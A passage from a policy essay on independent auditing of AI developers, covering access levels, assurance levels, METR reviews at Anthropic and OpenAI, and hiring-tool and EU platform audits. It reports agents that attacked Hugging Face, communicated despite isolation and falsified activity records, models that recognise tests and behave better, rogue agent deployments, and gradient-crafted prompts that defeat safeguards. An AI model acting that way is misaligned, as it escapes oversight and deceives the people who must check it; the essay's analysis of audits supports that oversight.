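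But inspection hasn't made auditing reliable. The board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The inspectors concentrate on risky audits, so the average audit is probably better. Auditors can also learn in advance which audits will be inspected. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, partly because former board employees it had hired had obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect.

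Brundage and colleagues want the AI equivalent to be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, with the government giving final approval to its standards. They would also require standard contract terms, so that a company couldn't shop for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. The KPMG case suggests extending those waiting periods to the overseer's employees.

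The permanent standards board that Manheim and colleagues propose would keep revising the standards and methods that auditors use, because companies can pick among inconsistent standards and technology soon makes them outdated. Such a board would have made little difference in Gujarat, where everyone knew how to measure smoke but some auditors didn't do it. In AI, where two honest auditors could disagree about what to measure, the board may have to come before inspectors, since an inspector can't discipline an auditor for breaking a standard that doesn't exist.

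The board's membership would then matter as much as the auditor's fee. If AI companies held most of the seats, they could still influence audits by setting the standards, even though they could no longer choose the auditor. The companies need some role, but an independent majority should have the final vote.

### A market with a handful of clients

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and about 40 audit firms. The White House accord covers six companies, and perhaps eight would face the strictest rules in the FRONTIER Act. An auditor that lost one of eight possible clients would lose an eighth of its market, and more if any of the other seven also dropped it.

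A firm with many clients in other industries might have less to lose by reporting honestly, but size doesn't reliably protect an auditor from pressure to please a client. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. That was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have survived without Enron, but the partners who handled the account had much more to lose.

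Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to work better in concentrated markets, because everyone hears about a failure, but they add that recent American experience suggests reputation isn't enough without regulation. Under random assignment, a new auditor might need months to understand a frontier developer's systems, so the researchers' suggestion of longer assignments for complex clients makes sense. But with three auditors and three-year terms, each developer would soon meet the same people again. An assigned auditor would also still depend on the developer's staff for explanations, and the staff could greatly slow an unwelcome auditor's work.

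AI audits differ most from Gujarat's in the re-checks. Gujarat's second team repeated a physical measurement with the same equipment. An AI re-check could repeat a test of how often Tarn's chatbot offers a crisis line, but no instrument measures whether a safety framework is adequate, so two auditors could disagree about that without either being dishonest.

One solution, which Duflo and colleagues mention as a theoretical scheme, is for the person who hires an inspector to secretly change something and see whether the inspector reports it. An AI overseer could plant a known fault in a test copy of a model, or make sure a set of records includes a flagged conversation that nobody reviewed. An auditor who failed to report the problem might be careless or lenient.

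### A trial for AI auditors

Eight frontier developers are too few for a randomized trial to settle much, but enough companies sell chatbots, hiring software and similar products. A state could recruit several hundred of them, perhaps by paying for the audits, and randomly divide them into four groups. Companies in two groups would choose their auditor, and companies in the other two would be assigned one. In each pair, one group's audits would be subject to random re-checks. The auditor's fee would be the same in every group. This would separate the effects of assigning auditors and re-checking audits, two of the reforms tested together in Gujarat.

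Some of the systems and records would contain planted faults, and the main result would be the share of these that auditors reported. Six months later, the researchers would also check whether the companies had fixed the real faults. Suppose auditors chosen by the companies missed 29% of the planted faults, the same as Gujarat's rate of false readings. With one planted fault per company, a study with about 125 companies in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to half that rate. The state would need many audit firms as well as many companies, because two lenient firms could otherwise distort the result.

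For the frontier developers, the bond study offers a better design. Two auditors, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by a public body, would assess the same developer at the same time, and neither would see the other's report before finishing its own. Eight developers with two assessments a year would produce 48 pairs of reports in three years. If the method of selection made no difference, the assigned auditor would have about a 1.5% chance of being the harsher one in 32 or more pairs. The true chance would be somewhat higher, because the same companies would appear repeatedly and the pairs wouldn't be fully independent.

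At the invented price of $5 million each, the 48 extra assessments would cost $240 million, a small sum for companies that each spend billions a year on AI. They would also give the public a second opinion in the meantime. The comparison couldn't prove that the harsher auditor was right, for the same reason the bond study couldn't, but planting faults in some of the assessments would help show which auditor was missing real problems.

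## What auditors can see and what they can find

An honest, well-paid auditor can still miss a dangerous fault, either because the company withholds the evidence or because nobody knows how to look for it. Critics of AI auditing doubt that companies will show outsiders enough, and that current methods could find the worst problems even if they did. Supporters reply that access is improving quickly. In 2026, outside evaluators worked in the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, where they read internal records and questioned staff.

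### What each kind of access reveals

In early 2024, outsiders who tested the leading companies' models generally had black-box access and a little documentation. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that these testers needed much more. The first four rows of this table follow their categories. The last two cover evidence that Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to have. The examples concern Tarn, the invented company whose chatbot handles suicidal users badly in long conversations.

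| Access | What the auditor gets | What it could reveal at Tarn |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The chatbot's answers to the auditor's messages | That the chatbot fails in a particular conversation |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word | How close the chatbot came to a different answer |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and the ability to retrain it | Harmful knowledge that the chatbot normally withholds |
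| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and internal test results | Why the chatbot fails, and whether Tarn already knew |
| Staff interviews | Explanations from the people who do the work | Whether employees follow the written procedure |
| Internal deployment | The models that employees use, and records of how Tarn monitors them | Dangers from models that the public never sees |

White-box access helps partly because it makes attacks more efficient. A black-box tester has to guess which wording will defeat a safeguard. An auditor with the model's weights can calculate which small changes to a message push the model towards a forbidden answer, and repeat the calculation until the message works. The resulting message may look like gibberish, so a human tester would be unlikely to think of it.

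An auditor who can retrain the model can also look for abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safeguards. This matters most if the company lets customers retrain the model or if someone might steal it.

The auditor can also study the model's internal activity. Suppose a chatbot is suspected of telling conservatives and liberals what each group wants to hear. A black-box tester can only compare many answers, while a white-box auditor can train a simple program to infer the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the program fails, the model may not represent the user's politics, which would make it less likely to tailor its answers to them. But the program may also fail because it is poorly designed or trained, and Casper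 and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

Documents and data can explain a fault that tests only reveal. If Tarn trained its chatbot on ratings from people who preferred agreeable answers, that might explain why the chatbot goes along with a despairing user. Internal test results would also show the auditor what Tarn had already tested, so the auditor could test other things.

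Google took the opposite view in 2021 while lobbying the European Union over the AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing more carefully, treating it as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model, show what the system actually does, and carry less risk of leaking the company's secrets.

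The two papers are compatible. Talking to Tarn's chatbot is the most direct way to test whether it offers a crisis line, and access to its weights would add little. Deeper access matters more when auditors want to know whether a model has a dangerous ability that it doesn't normally show.

Access can also come too late. Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so those tests couldn't have caught it. Apollo wants outsiders to have the same access as employees while a company is still building and using a model. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, but its argument about timing is right, because a model can cause damage inside a company months before any customer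 sees it.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 realistic conversations with a chatbot and finds no dangerous failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding none would be about 5% (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.0497). The auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%, but can't rule out a rate just under that, which would mean nearly 100,000 failures in 100 million similar conversations.

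This limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests without a failure. To bring it down to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million tests without a failure. Software could run that many, but it would also have to grade them, and it would grade some of the results wrongly.

Even the 0.1% limit holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the auditor produced the 3,000 conversations by slightly rewording 30 originals, they might provide little more evidence than 30 tests, which would only rule out rates above about 10%. The average rate is also the wrong measure for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can keep trying until something works.

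Conversation logs would help much more than extra tests. Suppose the auditor runs software over logs of the 100 million conversations, and it catches 80% of the 100,000 failures but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations. It would flag about 80,000 failures and 999,000 harmless conversations. An auditor who read 500 flagged conversations at random would expect to find about 37 real failures, whereas testing with 3,000 invented conversations might reveal none. But strangers would read some users' most private conversations.

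### Models that recognise tests

Some models can recognise signs that they are in a test and may behave better than they would with real users, which weakens every good result. Suppose a chatbot fails in 1% of real conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95% of tests. Only 150 of the auditor's 3,000 conversations would then be informative. The auditor would have a 22% chance of seeing no failures, and would in that case report a failure rate below 0.1% when the true rate was 1%.

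Models also respond differently depending on who seems to be asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Scientific American, September 2026) describes research in which the non-profit lab Transluce kept the tasks the same but changed whom the model appeared to be helping. The effects were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI labs.

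Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, said this was no longer visible in newer models and that the field didn't really know how to solve the problem.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample models' behavior when the models show no sign of detecting that they are being observed. Steinhardt objects that reviewing a random sample of real conversations doesn't help anticipate new problems. Auditors probably need both real conversations, to measure how a model normally behaves, and invented ones, to test for dangers that haven't yet occurred.

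### Four levels of assurance

Because audits vary widely in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose that every frontier audit state one of four AI Assurance Levels. A higher level means more confidence in the conclusion, whether it is good or bad for the company.

| Level | Scope and duration | Main access | What it can detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | One system, for a few weeks or months | Black-box access to several versions, with and without filters; a few internal documents | Obvious failures, if the company is telling the truth | $300,000–$600,000 |
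| 2: moderate | One or more systems and wider company practices, for months | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, incident records, interviews across departments | Carelessness and selective reporting in the areas examined | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | The whole company, for several years | White-box access to all models, any relevant employee or decision, continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Several million dollars a year |
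| 4: very high | The whole company, continuously | Tamper-evident records, checks on the chips, unannounced inspections by separate teams | Deliberate deception, even by a company with great resources | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and want the most advanced developers to reach level 2 soon. They suggest, for example, that level 2 could apply to any company that had, within the past year, built a system less than three months behind the best. They thought level 2 would be achievable by about mid-2026. They consider level 3 very difficult at present and level 4 infeasible, and want governments and companies to pay for research on both.

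At level 1, an auditor might conclude after three weeks that there was no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but would be relying on the company to have disclosed all its relevant models. At level 2, the auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model it was examining was the one the public was using, but would still assume that the areas sampled were typical and that nobody was lying.

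To catch a company that hides a model, the auditor has to check how the company used its computing power. If the company's chips could have done 100 units of work in three months and its records account for only 80, the auditor would ask what happened to the other 20. Chips also stand idle and break down, so a gap wouldn't prove that the company had trained a secret model, but the auditor would know where to look. At level 4, the chips themselves would provide evidence of what they had run, and Brundage and colleagues compare this to checking compliance with an arms-control treaty.

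The levels would be useful even if the cost estimates prove wrong, because they would stop a company from presenting three weeks of testing as proof that its system has no serious faults. Their weakness is that the confidence at each level comes from reasoning about what auditors should be able to find. Nobody has yet measured how many faults they actually find at level 1 and how many more they find at level 2.

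### Three reviews of frontier developers

METR carried out three reviews in 2026 that show how much access developers will grant and what they will let the public read.

For the first assessment, a pilot with an assessment period from mid-February to mid-March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR could read the models' unedited reasoning, and the companies supplied private information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop it.

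The companies couldn't veto the report, but they could redact private information or withdraw. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Readers therefore learned something about the industry but little about which of the four companies was most careless.

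The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in was shorter and more specific. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August, although OpenAI had planned for two days. After the investigators questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data, and later noted that some were missing, it invited them back and supplied more.

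In the longer investigation, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another when OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the number was previously believed to be one or two. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the activity records the investigators examined, so auditors can't assume that such records are accurate. The three investigators had too many records to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

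OpenAI decided which dates and questions the investigators would cover. It excluded its own investigation, its plans to fix the problem and earlier incidents during training. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents had done but not assess whether OpenAI had responded well. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and it limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in METR's private report. METR says the public report explains any other removal that was important to METR's conclusions.

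METR's review of Anthropic took much longer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews with employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

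METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. When AI speeds up a company's research, the company may have less time to notice and fix a dangerous change.

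A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examines Anthropic's own assessment of this danger. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed its early-warning threshold. A developer would have little reason to volunteer that doubt, so the public might not have learned of it from a self-assessment alone.

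The public could not check most of the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it. Other experts might therefore have interpreted the evidence differently if they had been able to see it.

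### Evaluators with desks and badges

Both companies have since begun longer arrangements. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team had six members and could publish its conclusions without a company veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require the team to redact some sensitive findings. An evaluator with this kind of access can publish a warning but may have to leave out the facts that would convince people.

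OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz welcomes them but thinks they fall short of a September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

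METR's first assessment will cover misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards the model for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work looks more like contracting than auditing.

Six Apollo staff members will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

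Apollo is also restricted in publishing what it learns from employees. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was down for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the system's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, but it makes interviews less valuable where they matter most, since employees often know things that nobody has written down.

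### The dismissals at OpenAI

Interviews also depend on employees feeling free to talk, which became harder to assume after a dispute at OpenAI. On 9 October 2026 the company said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), published by the Associated Press, reports both sides. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

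OpenAI said an investigation found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said it couldn't do its work without a high degree of trust. It didn't say publicly what information they had mishandled.

Korbak reported being told that the reason for the dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in. Korbak responded that talking to METR was part of the job and said OpenAI had given no further details. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also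 said that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. A company can legitimately dismiss someone who reveals secrets, even to an auditor, if the auditor's permission doesn't cover them. But even if OpenAI was right, other employees now know that they could lose their jobs over a mistake in dealing with an evaluator, and they may tell evaluators less.

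A written rule about what employees may tell an auditor would help both sides. It could let employees answer any question within the agreed scope and send doubtful cases to a named person who must decide quickly. Brundage and colleagues also want protected channels for whistleblowers, which would help an employee with a concern about that named person.

### Secrecy, security and the pace of development

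Anthropic says it withholds some information from the public because releasing it could help malicious people or reveal commercially sensitive details, such as those about computing power and training. The company presents outside evaluators as the solution, since they can examine the information and publish their reasoned conclusions.

When Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, he reserved Anthropic's right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that starts by reserving that right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Amodei said that Anthropic couldn't redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions.

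Chiodo's objection goes too far, because an evaluator who discloses that most of the best evidence is missing helps readers judge how far to trust the conclusion. But Edwards has a point about who decides what to leave out. Nearly everything inside an AI company can be called proprietary, and Anthropic decided what METR could publish in its review of Anthropic.

A company has a stronger case for withholding information from the public than from auditors. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors run their tests on the company's computers, perhaps after developing them on a mock version of the model. For the most sensitive work, auditors can use a secure room at the company. International nuclear inspectors already work on site, and financial auditors sign agreements that make them liable for leaks.

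Casper and colleagues add that auditors may be less likely than employees to pass secrets to a competitor, because AI companies constantly recruit one another's staff. Some of the technology for protecting secrets isn't ready, though. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried protected computing environments that hide the model from the tester and the tests from the company, but only with small models that weren't in public use.

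The public still cannot check a conclusion that rests on secret evidence. The most practical remedy is to give the unredacted report to a second independent expert or a public overseer, who would say whether the evidence supports the conclusion and whether each redaction was necessary.

Edwards calls putting auditors inside a company "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo describes auditors who get a desk and a badge, go to staff drinks on Fridays and find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. But Chiodo also says auditors mainly need access to people, because an auditor with a million documents and nobody to explain them can't get anything done. Auditors can't question staff for months without getting to know them. Rotating the auditors would limit the friendships, but each new team would have to learn the company's systems from scratch.

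Staffing may be the hardest part of keeping up. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. This seems excessive for a narrow audit, but it is about right for Amodei's purpose of confirming that companies are slowing down. If METR's estimate is correct, the auditors of a developer like Anthropic would be trying to follow research moving twice as fast as it did a year or two earlier. They can use AI to read more records, as the investigators at OpenAI did, but then someone has to check the AI's work.

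### Planting faults for auditors to find

Measuring what auditors find with different levels of access would help settle the argument over access. Anthropic researchers published one such experiment in March 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams that didn't know the objective to investigate the model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered the objective, but the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not.

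The result supports Casper and colleagues, but only weakly, because only one team failed. The hidden objective had also left traces in the training data that a team could search for, which a real fault might not do.

A larger trial could give dozens of teams copies of the same models and randomly assign each team a level of access. Some copies would contain a planted fault, such as a dangerous ability that appears only after a particular phrase, or a tendency to behave better in tests. Others would contain none, so that the trial could also measure false alarms. The organisers could plant faults in the records too, such as an internal model missing from the inventory or a safety test recorded as passed but never run. The teams would have to report their findings before learning which faults had been planted.

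If white-box teams found four-fifths of the faults and black-box teams one-fifth, developers would have trouble justifying black-box access alone for audits of high-risk models. If the difference were small, they could fairly argue that deeper access wasn't worth the added risk of leaks. The same trial could show whether a level 2 audit deserves more confidence than a level 1 audit, and whether teams that interview staff find faults that teams with only documents miss.

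Planted faults can't represent dangers nobody has imagined, and a careless safety culture would be difficult to plant. Investigators could fill part of this gap by reviewing earlier audits after every serious incident. They would ask whether the auditors had examined the system that failed, whether the company had shown them the relevant records, and whether someone with those records should have seen the problem coming.

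## What required audits of algorithms have revealed

Two laws already show what happens when algorithm audits are required. New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for a yearly audit, and the first reports came out in November 2024. Supporters expect required audits to reveal information to the public that companies would have kept quiet and to make companies fix what auditors find, while critics expect only paperwork.

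The public had learned very little from voluntary audits. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, the 2022 survey of the field, asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process. Seven linked to some documentation and four to results. Several said client agreements prevented them from sharing more. Most auditors (80%) had recommended changes that the company didn't make. Among everyone surveyed, 82% wanted the law to require disclosure, but they split almost evenly over whether companies should publish everything or only key figures. Cathy O'Neil, who runs an audit firm, worried that laws would define an audit too narrowly, and New York's law was the first real test of that concern.

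### How New York tests a hiring tool

Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test those tools every year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tools. The auditor compares how the tools treat people by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these categories.

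Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply to a bank, and its software advances 500 of the men and 360 of the women.

1. **Selection rates.** The software advances 50% of the men (500 ÷ 1,000) and 45% of the women (360 ÷ 800).
2. **Impact ratio.** The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate. The men's ratio is 1, and the women's is 0.90 (45 ÷ 50).
3. **Comparison.** US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, but on this measure the bank's software looks acceptable.

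If the tool gives scores and doesn't select anyone, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

Now suppose another 200 applicants didn't state their sex. The auditor leaves them out of the calculation and reports how many there were. If all 200 were women and the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 36% and their impact ratio 0.72. If it advanced them all, the women's rate would be 56%, higher than the men's. The published 0.90 could therefore hide a serious disparity in either direction.

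Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) did this calculation for real audits in *Auditing the Audits*. In 83% of the audits they collected, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Where the audit gave the number of applicants with missing data, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely, because it assumes that all of these applicants belonged to the same group. When the researchers assumed that they were distributed like the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

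The law sets no pass mark, so under it an employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 can post the result and keep using the tool. Federal discrimination law still applies, and rejected applicants could use the posted result as evidence in court.

### 391 employers, 18 audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers that were hiring in the city at the time, only 14 had posted an audit.

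These figures suggest widespread noncompliance but can't prove it, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces a human decision. Under the city's rules, this means the tool's output is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules the rest. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that each company decides for itself whether its use fits the definition. If two employers used identical software, one giving its score 51% of the weight and the other 49%, only the first would need an audit, but nobody outside the companies could see the weights.

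An employer with no posted audit may therefore use no such tool, or may have decided that its tool isn't covered. It may also have broken the law by never ordering an audit or by hiding the result of one. The researchers call this ambiguity "null compliance". They could count the employers that complied but not those that didn't. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

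There is some evidence that employers hid bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports the students found were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It didn't reply when the researchers asked why, but it may have stopped using the tool.

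Gerchick and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours searching and collected a larger set of 116 audits from 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They also found more bad results, with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is consistent with the earlier figure because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios. The results show that the law brought out information that employers had little reason to volunteer.

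Much of that information was poor. An employer can rely on data pooled from many companies, so its audit may include few or none of its own applicants. Auditors can also use invented test data when real data are too scarce. About 16% of the reports used invented data, and in one case the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such an audit does not measure how the tool treats real people. Some employers posted the new report at the same web address as the previous year's, which erased the evidence of any change.

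### What auditors and the state found

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed auditors and other specialists with the American institute Data & Society. In *Code & conduct*, Groves (2024) reports that the law "resoundingly failed" to create a strong auditing system that made hiring fairer. Auditors had trouble getting the data they needed, partly because the city placed the duty on employers, who often don't hold the data themselves. It had first intended to place the duty on the companies that build hiring tools, but changed its plans after lobbying.

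The interviews also showed that the law had benefits. It gave auditors a standard test, and some companies adopted wider safeguards that they might otherwise have skipped. One interviewee compared the law to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made before the others. That seems a fair description of the test, which other cities could improve, but it is too generous to the rules on who must take it.

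Enforcement was weak as well. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, though applicants often don't know that software screened them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

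Some employers that posted nothing about AI on their websites were therefore probably breaking the law. According to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reproduced, the department had particular trouble identifying breaches when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI performs these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. The audit duty was still in force when Cunningham and Witt (2026) reviewed it in August. The city council has also ordered a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees (City of New York, *Local Law 25 of 2026*, 2026). The study may lead to a better definition, but it doesn't itself require more employers to commission audits.

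### Europe's audits of large platforms

The Digital Services Act avoids the worst problem with New York's law, which is that outsiders cannot tell who owes an audit. Article 37 of the Act requires audits of services that are above its 45-million-user threshold and that the European Commission has formally designated. Outsiders could therefore see that reports from the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX were missing as of December 2025.

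Each company chooses its own auditor. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round. A few months before those audit reports appeared, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that traditional audit firms could impose their standard methods on this new work and dilute more ambitious ideas. Those firms did get most of the audits, and they largely carried them out as the paper had warned.

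KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two rounds of audits. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in showing that the system works.

| Result | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports published | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Positive overall, with or without comments | 1 | 2 |
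| Individual obligations judged negative | 11% | 6% |
| Individual obligations judged positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual obligations judged positive | 72% | 79% |

A single breach is normally enough to make an overall opinion negative, so these opinions sound alarming but are nearly useless for comparing companies. The results for individual obligations are more informative, and they suggest that platforms were breaking fewer rules in the second year. However, the three percentages add up to 100 in each round, so they leave out every obligation on which the auditor reached no conclusion. An auditor who stops judging a difficult obligation can therefore make the figures look better.

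### What the European reports disclosed

The most common failure in the second round of audits was in how platforms respond to people who report illegal content. Platforms must promptly tell these people the decision and how to challenge it. Auditors gave 43% of platforms a negative opinion on this, up from 15% a year earlier. Platforms improved on their public libraries of advertisements, where negative opinions fell from about 63% to 19%.

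The audits also showed the public how companies interpret vague legal terms. The law requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that Facebook counted seven violations in a year as frequent, and that the penalty began with a 24-hour block. Critics who think this is too lenient can now dispute a specific threshold. By contrast, the risk assessments that the companies wrote themselves added little to what they had already published, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments*.

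But EY, which audited Facebook, didn't say whether seven was too many. Under its contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, EY would give no opinions on how to interpret the law. Where the law was vague, EY used Meta's definitions or repeated the legal text, so it was checking Meta partly against Meta's own standards.

Such an audit can miss a problem when the auditor hasn't decided what the law requires. Large platforms must offer users a feed that isn't based on profiling them. Campaign groups complained that Facebook and Instagram didn't keep this feed on after users chose it. EY didn't report this as a problem. It had never decided whether the law required the platforms to keep a user's choice, so it had no reason to test whether they did.

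Auditors were even more cautious about algorithms. EY, KPMG and Deloitte all stated that they gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the platforms' algorithmic systems. EY did check that the main factors in YouTube's recommendation system matched the public description, but that check does not show whether the system steers teenagers towards self-harm videos.

Albert finds that auditors mostly checked for documents and procedures when they examined the broadest duty, which is to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Platforms must assess the risks of a major new feature before they launch it. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to do these assessments, but did not say whether the platform had already launched a feature that needed one.

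Auditors also disagreed about what simpler rules meant. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on one narrow duty, letting users declare that a post is commercial. The auditors interpreted the duty differently, yet all eight platforms passed. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined all nineteen first-round reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data.

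The firms had an excuse in the first year, because there were no accepted benchmarks and a strict reading of the law might have proved wrong. But an auditor can state its interpretation and let a regulator or court correct it.

### Gaps where regulators were investigating

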